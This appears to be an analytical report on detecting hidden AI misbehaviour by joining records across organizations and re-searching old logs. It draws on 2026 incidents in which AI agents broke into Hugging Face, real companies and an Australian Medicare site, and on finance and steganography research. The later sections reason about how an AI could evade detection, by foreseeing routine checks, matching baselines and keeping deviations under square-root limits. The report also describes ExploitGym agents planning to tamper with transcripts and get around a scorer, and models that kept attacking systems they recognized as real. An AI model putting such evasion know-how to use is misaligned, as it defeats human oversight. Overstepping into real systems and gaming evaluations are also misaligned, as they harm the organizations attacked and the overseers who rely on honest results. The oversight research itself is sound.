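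The case is therefore good evidence that comparing records can identify who was responsible when two organizations have each noticed something wrong. It offers almost no evidence that this would work against a careful AI, because the comparison began only after an alert, as in the ROME case.

### Why organizations don't compare records

It helped that Hugging Face and OpenAI already did business together, that Hugging Face had publicly reported its intrusion within days, and that OpenAI had a practical reason to make contact. Other organizations would often face at least four obstacles.

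**Reluctance to disclose.** A company that reports an incident may lose customers or be sued. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI and that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. Cooperation between the two companies seems to have gone better than public disclosure, since Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive praising OpenAI's help.

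Public reports also tend to leave out details that other investigators need. To search its logs for signs that the same agents entered its systems, a company needs account names, addresses, file fingerprints and times. OpenAI's report includes many times but calls the storage service only "Organization 1" and doesn't name the account. OpenAI says it worked with the affected third parties, but an organization that nobody has identified as affected would have little to search for.

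How outsiders treat a company that cooperates can affect whether the next one does. METR acknowledges that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. It stands by its findings, but the same pressure would apply to anyone who needs a company's permission to see its records.

**Confidentiality.** Agent transcripts can reveal how a company trains and tests its models, and OpenAI removed some details for that reason. Security logs contain live credentials and descriptions of weaknesses. Sending them to a commercial model for analysis also discloses them to its provider, who may refuse the work, as Hugging Face found. METR also ran into filters at first, but OpenAI switched them off for the inquiry. An investigator without such an arrangement would need their own capable model.

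Privacy law can limit what organizations share, because logs often identify people and an agent's transcript can include any private data the agent has read. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for sharing personal data and should share no more than the purpose requires. Network security counts as a legitimate interest under the regulation, so it doesn't forbid companies from comparing records for that purpose. But a company can more easily justify answering a specific question about two credentials than handing over a year of logs in case they prove useful.

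Join keys such as tool-call numbers and employee accounts rarely carry over from one company to another. OpenAI identifies an agent by its model and run, while Hugging Face sees an account, a token and a network address. The investigators could match the two companies' records because the agents had carried objects from one company to the other. Without such an object, they would have had to link records by time, size or content, which is less certain.

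### Comparing lists without revealing them

Two organizations can sometimes find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. The simplest way is for each to run its list of stolen credentials through the same hash function and send the other the resulting fingerprints. Matching fingerprints reveal a shared credential. This works for long random credentials because nobody can guess one. A credential with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

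Fingerprinting doesn't protect network addresses. The older, still common kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the recipient could fingerprint them all in a few minutes and recover every address on the list. Email addresses are vulnerable too, because the recipient can try all the ones it knows.

A method called private set intersection avoids this by adding a secret from each side. Suppose OpenAI chooses a secret number a and Hugging Face chooses b. They agree on a large prime number p and do all their arithmetic as remainders after division by p. OpenAI raises each fingerprint H(x) to the power a and sends the result. Hugging Face raises it to the power b. They then do the same to Hugging Face's list in the opposite order. A shared entry ends up with the same value either way:

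(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a = H(x)^(ab)

If p = 23, a = 6, b = 15 and an entry's fingerprint is 5, OpenAI sends 8, which Hugging Face turns into 2. Hugging Face sends 19, which OpenAI also turns into 2. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither side can work out the other's secret, so neither can test guesses on its own computer. Either side could still add guesses to its own list, so they should limit how many entries each may submit.

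OpenAI and Hugging Face didn't need this in July, because OpenAI was reporting the credentials anyway so that Hugging Face could replace them. It would be more useful for routine checks, before either side knows anything is wrong. Like any exact join, it misses entries that the two sides format differently, and they would still have to work out what a match means.

### What pooling adds in finance

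Banks have faced this problem for much longer. A money launderer can spread transfers over several banks so that each one sees only ordinary payments. The Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, has tried to measure how much banks could gain from analysing payments together.

Its Project Aurora, which reported in 2023, created artificial payment data containing known laundering schemes. It compared what investigators could find using data from one bank, a whole country and several countries. It also tested ways for banks to analyse their data jointly without exposing it, such as doing calculations on encrypted data and training a shared model while each bank keeps its own records. The best approaches found up to three times as many complex laundering schemes as the traditional approach, in which each bank applies fixed rules to its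 own payments, and cut false alarms by up to 80%.

Those figures are upper limits. The joint approaches used more data and more advanced methods, including models that analyze the network of payments instead of each payment separately. So a single bank might have achieved some of the improvement with better software.

Project Hertha, which the Hub and the Bank of England completed in 2025, gives a better idea of what the additional view contributes. A payment system carries transfers between all the banks that use it, but holds much less information about customers than their banks do. The project simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, then tested whether analysis at the level of the payment system would help the banks find illicit accounts. With that help, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they found alone, and 26% more when the pattern of crime was one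 they hadn't seen before.

The larger gain for new patterns is encouraging, because an investigator looking for a hidden AI is unlikely to know what its actions will look like. But both projects used synthetic data, so the methods were tested on crimes their designers had imagined, and real launderers might behave differently. The synthetic data did let the researchers count the criminals each method missed, which is nearly impossible with real payments.

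Financial records are also easier to join. When money moves between two banks, both record the same payment under a common reference from the payment system. Two companies that an AI agent has visited may have no recorded event in common. If pooling improves detection by only 12% when records share identifiers, investigators shouldn't expect a larger gain for AI agents without evidence, and no comparable experiment seems to have measured one.

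### Duties and channels for AI incidents

The main laws on reporting AI incidents require companies to report to governments, not to one another. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One category of critical safety incident is a loss of control that causes death or injury, which wouldn't cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

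A government office could use such reports to make joins that companies can't. If two companies reported the same storage account within a few days, an official comparing their reports would notice the match. This works only if the reports include join keys, which a summary written for a regulator may omit.

Companies can also share information voluntarily. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. OpenAI was a member, but Hugging Face wasn't. Such an agreement can help developers learn from one another's incidents, but a company that hosts data, runs a website or sells storage will often hold the other records needed to trace an agent's actions.

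Security teams have older channels for sharing the addresses and file fingerprints used in an attack, and a 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits for doing so. Congress let the law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it temporarily, so companies can't count on the protection lasting. The law covers information about cybersecurity threats, and a company might doubt whether that includes the transcript of an agent that behaved strangely but hadn't yet broken into anything.

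## Searching old records again with new data and methods

A retrospective search examines stored records using a question, dataset or method that nobody used when the records were new. For example, when a company publishes an account of an AI incident, other companies can search the records they kept to check whether the same thing happened to them, even if they suspected nothing at the time. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both found break-ins by their own models through retrospective searches, weeks or months after the event.

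### From a new clue to a checked finding

Suppose the company in the earlier examples learns in October that one of its restricted documents is circulating outside. An investigator could go back through the records in four steps:

1. Turn the news into something the logs can answer, such as which accounts opened that document and which files carried its fingerprint.
2. List the sources that still cover the period, and note the ones that don't.
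3. Run the same search for a few documents that never left the company, to see how many hits turn up anyway.
4. Check each hit against the circumstances on the day of the entry.

Checking an old record against the conditions that applied when it was made prevents many mistakes. If a company withdrew an agent's access to a folder in June, a March entry showing the agent opening that folder may look like a violation to someone reading it in October, but the agent had permission at the time. The investigator therefore needs the permissions, address assignments, model version and instructions that applied in March.

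The investigator should also ask whether a reviewer in March could have recognized the problem. If the log already contained everything needed, the company could have caught it by reading more carefully. More careful reading would not have helped if the decisive information arrived only later, and in that case the company could discover the problem only because it had kept the log.

### Breaches that came to light in 2026

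OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests to find out whether Claude had got online from environments that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day, the reviewers had identified break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. Only six of the runs were involved.

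Anthropic describes this as a review of transcripts and mentions no join with other records. It may not have needed one, because the transcripts contained clear evidence. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It continued the attack in all four runs even though its reasoning text showed that it had recognized the system as real.

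In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in its reasoning, the model had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it later convinced itself that everything was simulated. Anyone who read the right transcript could have seen the problem, so this was not a case of actions that look normal in each record. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

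Anthropic could reach only two of the three organizations that Claude broke into, and neither had detected the activity.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also during tests that Irregular ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. According to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July, after learning about the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own findings on 27 July, which may have prompted Irregular more directly. Neither news report identifies the records that revealed the break-ins, so it's unclear whether anyone joined them. Google told the affected companies but didn't think a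 public announcement was necessary, because it believed the model had done no damage.

The third case involved an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, still 18 June in the United States, the agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

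OpenAI discovered this through a review of "misaligned model activity" that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

| Break-in | First known date | Developer learned of it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it |
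|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, three organizations | April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Gemini, three companies | May | Late July | Unclear | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare website | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

The published accounts of the Medicare case also describe a search of OpenAI's own runs. Those records could be joined with the server's only when OpenAI contacted Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. If the file or a log entry for it survived, the agency could match its name and time to OpenAI's transcript. The match would help distinguish the agent's actions from those of any other intruder who had found the same flaw. The server may also have logged the requests it refused, since Australia's prime minister said the agent had met blocks and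 found a way around them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is investigating why its systems didn't detect the break-in.

Later information can also change how an earlier finding looks. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister described the agent's visits to three other government sites as "entirely normal". According to a later timeline from Information Age, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

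The attack on Hugging Face led to all three discoveries, because it was conspicuous enough to make developers look at what their own models had been doing. The cases are good evidence that stored records can expose an AI months later. They are much weaker evidence that joining records helps, and they don't show what a search would find if the AI had also kept its transcript looking ordinary.

### Stock options with convenient dates

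Researchers who studied pay at American companies exposed misconduct by joining records that looked ordinary. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. Some companies backdated their options by picking a past day when the price was low and recording it as the grant date.

Suppose a board decides on 20 May to grant its chief executive options on 100,000 shares, which are trading at $30. If the paperwork gives the date as 1 May, when the shares closed at $20, the executive starts with a profit of $1 million. An auditor who checks the filing against the price records will find that they agree, because the filing shows a grant on 1 May at $20 and the shares did close at $20 that day.

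The pattern shows only when someone compares many grants with the share prices before and after them. In 2005 Erik Lie, a finance researcher at the University of Iowa, did this for 5,977 grants made to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Heron and Lie's *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (2007) summarizes his finding that share prices tended to do unusually badly before the grant date and unusually well after it.

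Lie found the same pattern even in the part of the price movement that followed the whole market. Executives might have produced the pattern without false dates by using what they knew about their own companies, but they were unlikely to know when the whole market would rise. Lie concluded that unless executives could forecast the market, someone must have chosen the dates afterwards.

*What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* (Heron and Lie, 2009) estimated how common backdating was. Heron and Lie joined records of 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies, dated between 1996 and 2005, to share prices. For each grant, they subtracted the stock's return over the 20 trading days before the grant date from its return over the 20 trading days after it.

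If nobody manipulated the dates, about half of these differences should be negative. Let p be the fraction of manipulated grants, and assume that all of them have positive differences. The honest grants split evenly, so the fraction of negative differences is

q = ½ × (1 − p), which gives p = 1 − 2q

About 43.2% of the differences were negative, so the estimate is 1 − 2 × 0.432, or 13.6%. The figure varied widely between types of grant.

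| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| All grants | 13.6% |
| Irregularly timed grants at the market price | 18.9% |
| – dated before 29 August 2002 | 23.0% |
| – dated later | 10.0% |
| – dated later and reported on time | 7.0% |
| – dated later and reported late | 19.9% |
| All grants reported within one day | 0.3% |

On 29 August 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring executives to report stock option grants within two business days, which left little time to look back and pick a better grant date.

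Heron and Lie considered two other explanations. Companies might grant options after their share price has fallen, or just before announcing good news. Either practice would also raise the estimate, but a company could do both and still report the grant the same day. The estimate for grants reported within a day was 0.3%, which suggests that these practices explain little of the pattern.

They also checked the assumption that half of the differences would normally be negative. For each company, they replaced the real grant date with a random one three to six months earlier or later. Slightly more than half of those differences were negative, so the formula would have given an estimate a little below zero. This suggests the original estimates were slightly too low. They would also be too low if some backdated grants had negative differences, which could happen if a company picked the lowest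 price of the previous month and the shares then rose less than they had before.

A reliable estimate for thousands of grants says much less about any one of them. Among irregularly timed grants at the market price, 18.9% were manipulated and, under the method's assumptions, half of the other 81.1% had positive differences by luck. The chance that a grant with a positive difference was manipulated is therefore

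0.189 / (0.189 + 0.811 × 0.5) ≈ 32%

Someone who accused every company with a positive difference would be wrong about two times in three. To prove that a particular company backdated a grant, investigators would need other evidence, such as a record of when the board actually met.

The statistics were still enough to prompt a search for that evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probe Into Stock Options May Widen* credited the researchers' work with setting off the federal investigations. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under government investigation, according to a count that Heron and Lie cite.

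The method worked partly because no company controlled both sources. An executive could choose the date on a filing but couldn't change the market's record of the share price. Both sources also lasted for more than a decade, and there were enough grants for a modest imbalance to stand out.

### Linking old text with new models

An investigator can sometimes learn more from old records by using a new method, without any new data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could use what people had written online to tell that two accounts belonged to the same person. A language model can start from ordinary comments, whereas an earlier technique, which matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film ratings, needed data already arranged as ratings or categories.

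The method has four steps:

1. A model summarizes the revealing details in each account, such as the person's job, city and interests.
2. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers and finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar.
3. A model compares the best candidates and chooses the likeliest match.
4. The system scores its confidence in each match and discards those below a cut-off.

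Lermen and colleagues measured precision (the share of proposed matches that are right) and recall (the share of true matches that the method finds). A stricter cut-off raises precision but lowers recall. They compared their method with a version of the Netflix technique adapted to each task.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Older technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to an account on Hacker News, a technology forum | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
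| Match a Reddit user's film comments in one community to those in others | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier comments to later ones | 10,000 | About a third | Near 0% |

The last task is the closest to an investigator's problem of linking an abandoned account to a newer one. Lermen and colleagues left a one-year gap between the two sets of comments so that shared news stories wouldn't reveal which accounts matched. The film comments all date from 2024, before the model that compared them, GPT-5.2, existed.

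The method also worked better on users who had written more. In the film task, at 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Comments that each seemed harmless when posted could together identify the person who wrote them.

The main tests guaranteed that every person had a match among the candidates, which a real investigator can't assume. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for cases where some people have no match. Let π be the fraction of people who have a match. For those people, let T be how often the method finds the right match and W how often it chooses a wrong one. Let F be how often it proposes a match for someone who has none.

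precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 45%, W is 0.45% and F is 0.5%. If everyone has a match, the precision is 99%. If only one person in 100 has a match, the precision drops to about 47%, because nearly all the searches are for people with no match, and any match those searches return is false. A stricter cut-off can restore the precision but lowers recall. In the test with the one-year gap, a simpler version of the method still found about 9% of true matches at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match.

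Recall is probably lower in real use than in the tests. To know the right answers, the researchers used either people who had publicly linked their accounts, with direct identifiers removed, or single accounts divided in two. People who link their accounts may be less careful than those who want to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account are naturally alike. The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real use better than recall does. That expectation is less convincing for people who deliberately plant false details, because the tests didn't include them.

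The study linked people's accounts, and its method might not work as well on AI agents. A person's job and home town stay much the same from one account to another, but an agent may remember nothing between runs. Thousands of agents may also run on the same model and write in much the same way. An investigator would have to rely on what stayed with an agent from one run to the next, such as its instructions, its memory files or an unusual goal.

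### What weakens a late search

The most obvious limit is that records expire, and the retention rules described earlier leave little time to search them. Services Australia's staff began checking OpenAI's report on 14 September, 87 days after the break-in. If the server had kept its logs for 90 days, like the file server in the earlier inventory, the relevant entries would have been deleted three days later, before the public heard about the break-in.

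Ordinary activity also changes, so an investigator has to use a baseline from the same period as the records being searched. Suppose an agent made about 40 tool calls a day in April and about 100 a day after an upgrade in July. A day in April with 80 calls would look low against October's baseline, although it was twice the normal number for April. Heron and Lie dealt with a similar problem by taking their comparison dates from the same companies within six months of each grant. An investigator can do the same only if the organization has kept its ordinary records, rather than saving storage by keeping only the entries that triggered alerts.

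Old identifiers can mislead too, because cloud companies reassign network addresses just as company networks do. If a report published in June lists an address that a hostile agent used, a match in January's logs might point to an innocent customer who was renting that address at the time.

Each new search of old logs is another chance to find a suspicious pattern by coincidence. Investigators should record the searches that found nothing, so that others can judge how surprising a hit is.

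Even a correct finding may come too late to prevent the harm. By the time Anthropic read the transcript, Claude had stolen credentials from a security company whose scanner had run the malicious package. The 2002 reporting rule for stock options came three years before Lie published his analysis, and the estimated share of manipulated grants more than halved after it. Prompt reporting seems to have prevented much backdating that joining the records later could only have exposed.

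A late finding can still limit further damage if it reaches someone who can act on it. In the Medicare case, Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the website had the flaw, so other intruders could have been using it since June. OpenAI's search found the break-in within 54 days, but the company took at least 29 more days to email the agency. Information Age reports that the email then sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public.

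## Judging whether an AI could foresee the analyses that would expose it

The argument that unforeseen joins endanger a hidden AI has five premises:

1. Accurate records of its actions survive.
2. At least one join of those records would reveal what it did.
3. Someone will make such a join, recognize what it shows and act on it.
4. The AI can't tell beforehand which joins people will make.
5. The AI can't make its actions look ordinary under all the joins they might make.

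If all five are true, the AI can't count on staying hidden. The first three can fail for reasons unrelated to its foresight, so an AI that predicts badly can still escape. Logs expire, and some harmful actions look ordinary even in combination. People can also join the right records and then do nothing, as OpenAI's responders did in June 2026.

The last two premises are about the AI's abilities, and how plausible they are depends on how many joins it has to worry about.

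### Every possible join, or only the joins people make

Under the strong requirement, an AI stays hidden only if its actions look normal under every possible join. A company with 20 record sources has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of sources. The number of combinations of two or more is

2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555

Even this count is too low, because an investigator can join the same sources on different keys or over different periods, test them for different patterns, and add records held by other organizations. An AI that did anything substantial would probably look odd in at least one of these joins, but so would innocent agents.

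But analysts try very few of them. Someone who examined one combination a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost nine years of working days to get through them all. A computer could do it much faster, but people would still have to separate the real patterns from the coincidences.

The weak requirement therefore matters more in practice, because an AI stays hidden if its actions look normal under the joins people actually make and act on. An AI would struggle to meet the strong requirement across the million combinations, but it could fail and still not be caught.

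An agent that foresees a join can also still be exposed by it. Suppose the agent in the earlier 20-day example foresaw that someone would compare its file access with the software releases, and opened the restricted folder only on the 10 days without a release. If the two activities were independent, they would be as unlikely to share no days as to share all 10, so the new pattern would be equally suspicious. To look ordinary, the agent would have to know how often the two activities normally coincide.

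### How likely exposure is without foresight

Suppose there are 20 revealing joins that the AI didn't foresee, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. That might mean a 10% chance that someone makes the join, a 50% chance that they recognize what it shows and a 40% chance that they act on it. If the 20 joins are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the AI is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 33%

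If 20 independent joins each have a 5% chance of exposing an AI, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. So the AI could face a serious risk of exposure even though each join is unlikely to expose it.

The joins aren't independent, however, because one suspicion prompts many of them. An investigator who has made none of the 20 joins may make half of them in a week after an alert. Suppose an investigation has a 4% chance of starting, and gives each revealing join a 50% chance of exposing the AI. Each join still has a 2% chance of exposing it overall, but the AI's total risk is now only about 4%, because nobody makes any of the joins without an investigation.

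| Chance that each join exposes the AI | Total risk if the joins are independent | Total risk if all depend on one investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 4% |
| 5% | 64% | 10% |

The table's last column assumes that only an investigation can expose the AI, and that once one begins, each join has a 50% chance of doing so. Under these assumptions, the AI is almost certain to be caught if anyone investigates. It would therefore gain little from predicting particular joins and much more from predicting what makes people suspicious.

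Some of those suspicions arise from other AIs' behaviour, so an AI can't prevent the resulting searches by avoiding suspicion itself. Anthropic searched its old test runs in July 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Suppose 10 AIs work on similar systems and each has an independent 4% chance of prompting a search that covers them all. The chance of at least one search is about 34%, close to the original figure for 20 independent joins.

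Limited foresight could still help an AI a great deal if investigators mostly make the same few joins. Suppose any of 20 joins would expose it, and investigators have a 20% chance of making each of 5 routine joins and a 1% chance of making each of the other 15. If these chances are independent, an AI that foresees none of the joins has a 72% chance of exposure. An AI that foresees only the five routine joins, and avoids being exposed by them, cuts this to 14%. The argument that an AI would struggle to stay hidden is therefore weakest where investigators follow a standard checklist.

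These probabilities illustrate how the risk depends on the assumptions and don't come from data. Anyone who quotes the 33% figure without stating the independence assumption is probably overstating the risk to the AI.

### Hiding in ordinary data

An AI that foresees a join still has to make its actions look ordinary in the joined records. Researchers have studied a similar problem in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data, such as a photograph. An observer tries to tell whether the data contains a message.

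Cachin proposed a way to measure the observer's difficulty in 1998. Let P₀(x) be the probability that ordinary activity produces a record x, and P₁(x) the probability of the same record when someone is hiding something. The relative entropy between them is

D = Σ P₀(x) × ln(P₀(x) / P₁(x))

The sum covers every possible record, and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, D is zero and no test can help the observer. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives Cachin's definition, under which a method is ε-secure if D is less than a chosen small number ε. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* notes that one looser requirement still allows the observer's chance of error to fall to zero as the data accumulate.

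For example, suppose each record of an agent's work has a 50% chance of containing a certain harmless feature, and the chance rises to 50.7% when the agent is hiding something. The relative entropy is then about 0.0001 nats per record.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, show how to turn this number into a limit on detection. Their argument has three steps:

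1. For the best possible test, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate equals the total variation distance, a measure of how little the two sets of probabilities overlap.
2. A result called Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(D/2).
3. Relative entropy adds up over independent records, so n records have a total of n × D.

Together these give

hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(nD/2)

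If D is 0.0001, no test of 100 records can have a hit rate more than 7 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. A test that flags 1% of innocent agents would therefore catch at most 8% of guilty ones. For a test of 10,000 records, the maximum gap rises to 71 points.

| Records | Average with the feature, innocent agent | Average with the feature, hiding agent | Standard deviation | Ceiling on any test | Best test in this example |
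|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50.7 | 5 | 7 points | about 6 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,071 | 50 | 71 points | about 52 points |

The hiding agent behaves the same way in both rows. It becomes easier to detect because the excess grows in proportion to the number of records, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Beyond 20,000 records, the formula no longer limits the test.

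### The price of staying hidden

An agent that wants to keep the ceiling at 7 points therefore has to become more careful as its records accumulate. In the example, it could add about 0.7 extra records with the feature over 100 records and about 7 over 10,000, which is only 10 times as many in 100 times as much data.

This is a square-root law, and similar ones hold for hidden messages. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a collection of data that is four times the size of another but can hold a message only twice as long at the same risk of detection. Bash and colleagues proved a version for radio signals hidden in noise. If the sender exceeds the limit, then over a long enough transmission either the observer almost certainly detects it or the receiver can't read the message reliably. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low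 Probability of Detection* (2015), Wang, Wornell and Zheng derived the limit from a cap on relative entropy and extended it to channels with a fixed set of symbols.

The law has exceptions. Wang and colleagues' result for those channels applies only if no mixture of active signals looks exactly like silence. Similarly, if some mixture of an AI's harmful actions could leave exactly the same records as ordinary work, this result wouldn't limit how much it could do. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square-root results "with a pinch of salt", because in some models the amount hidden grows in direct proportion to the data. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) gives such a case for messages carried by timing, where the sender and receiver share a large enough secret key.

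The comparison with hidden messages also doesn't apply when a single record is decisive, because the formula describes small deviations that an investigator adds up. If a restricted document's fingerprint appears in a public release, the investigator doesn't need 10,000 records, because innocent activity would almost never produce that match.

### Knowing the whole baseline

The hiding agent in the example could choose to stay only 0.7 points above normal because it knew that normal was 50%. An AI that doesn't know what is normal can't tell how far it deviates. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains that perfect hiding is possible only for someone who knows the probabilities of ordinary data. Nobody knows them perfectly for digital media such as photographs, so every practical hiding method is imperfect.

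For joined records, the baseline includes how the sources vary together. Suppose two logs each show activity on half of all days, and innocent activity in one is independent of activity in the other. The logs should then agree (both active or both quiet) on about 50% of days. An AI keeps each log active on half the days but makes them agree on 60%.

| What the two logs show on a day | Innocent activity | Hiding AI |
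|---|---|---|
| Both active | 25% | 30% |
| Only the first active | 25% | 20% |
| Only the second active | 25% | 20% |
| Neither active | 25% | 30% |

The relative entropy is zero for either log alone, so no test of that log can distinguish the AI from innocent activity. It is about 0.02 nats per day for the joined logs. After 100 days, an investigator who raised an alarm at 55 or more days of agreement would catch the AI about 87% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 18%. Learning what is normal in each log separately would not have protected the AI from this join.

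The amount an AI would have to learn grows quickly with the number of sources. If each of twenty sources shows either activity or no activity on a given day, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, each with its own probability. An AI that needs to meet only the weak requirement could ignore most of these combinations, but it would have to know which ones.

Some methods of hiding messages don't need a known baseline. According to *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), an early such method matched ordinary data perfectly only as the length of the hidden message approached infinity. A later method achieved a perfect match when every item in the data was independent and followed the same probabilities. A company's records don't meet that condition, because they change with deadlines, holidays and software upgrades.

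Investigators don't know the baseline perfectly either. Bash and colleagues assume an observer who knows both sets of probabilities and uses the best possible test, so a real investigator will do worse. In the earlier example of 50 uploads, a small error in the investigator's baseline caused many more false alarms. Uncertainty about what is normal therefore also protects the AI. It helps the investigator only if they have better records of ordinary activity than the AI does, which is likely when the join includes another organization's data.

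### What the agents expected in July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face offer the most direct evidence so far of how AI systems prepare for someone to check their records. In their test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. METR reports that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate any task's flag without breaking into anything.

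The agents did not simply submit the flag, because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained it in the wrong way. They expected the scorer to check where the flag first appeared, so an agent that had already seen the calculated flag called itself "poisoned". Some agents warned newcomers not to look at it.

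METR understands that OpenAI never ran this check, and that the agents could have cheated successfully with the flag they already had. Instead, most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began was on projects to get around the check. At least 20% of the agents in METR's collection showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about half under looser criteria.

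The mistake also contributed to the agents' exposure. They were preparing for an analysis that nobody was going to do, which led them to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and two companies noticed the attack. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents who joined during the busiest hour and found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, though METR did not check those classifications in detail.

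The agents paid much less attention to their stored reasoning text, although a scorer that could read the full transcript could have read that too. One agent asked itself whether its thoughts were logged and seemed to decide that only its actions mattered. METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning text, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it, or they may have taken the idea from the ExploitGym paper. The agents left this text alone, and investigators later used it to learn what the agents had been trying to do.

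Some of their expectations were more accurate. Several agents found logs on their own machines that they could edit, but concluded that a scorer would rely on a copy elsewhere, which METR thinks was probably right. The agents also experimented on the scorer and discovered the beginning of the exact command that ran it. Several gave up their own chance of passing to help with such experiments. So a group of agents can learn about an examiner by probing it, though here the probing left messages and transcripts that METR could read.

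The agents were worse at forecasting how the systems around them would behave. Their working environments sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, and the agents tried to predict when. They first blamed a shortage of memory, but found too many counterexamples. One agent announced a regular schedule on very little evidence, and its prediction failed. The agents did not expect the large waves of restarts around midnight on 11 July. Another agent measured the gap between two waves, predicted a third and persuaded others to hurry, but no wave came at that time. The agents eventually built an automatic system to record the restarts, which seems to have revealed one minor detail of how the restarts worked.

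An investigation months later should be harder for an AI to predict than a restart, because the AI may never have observed an investigation. But even if the agents were bad at forecasting restarts, they could still be good at predicting people, because language models have read a great deal about people.

The case is evidence that current AI systems can anticipate a later check of their records and still get its details wrong. It is weaker evidence of how well they would predict a human investigator, because METR found that they rarely reasoned about human detection. They may have been unable to plan for it or may not have tried.

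### Tests of how well AI can avoid being caught

METR examined this ability more broadly in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the results.

The report focused on "rogue deployments", in which a set of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant scale if the company actively investigated. The agents performed much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary than on engineering tasks where progress was easy to check.

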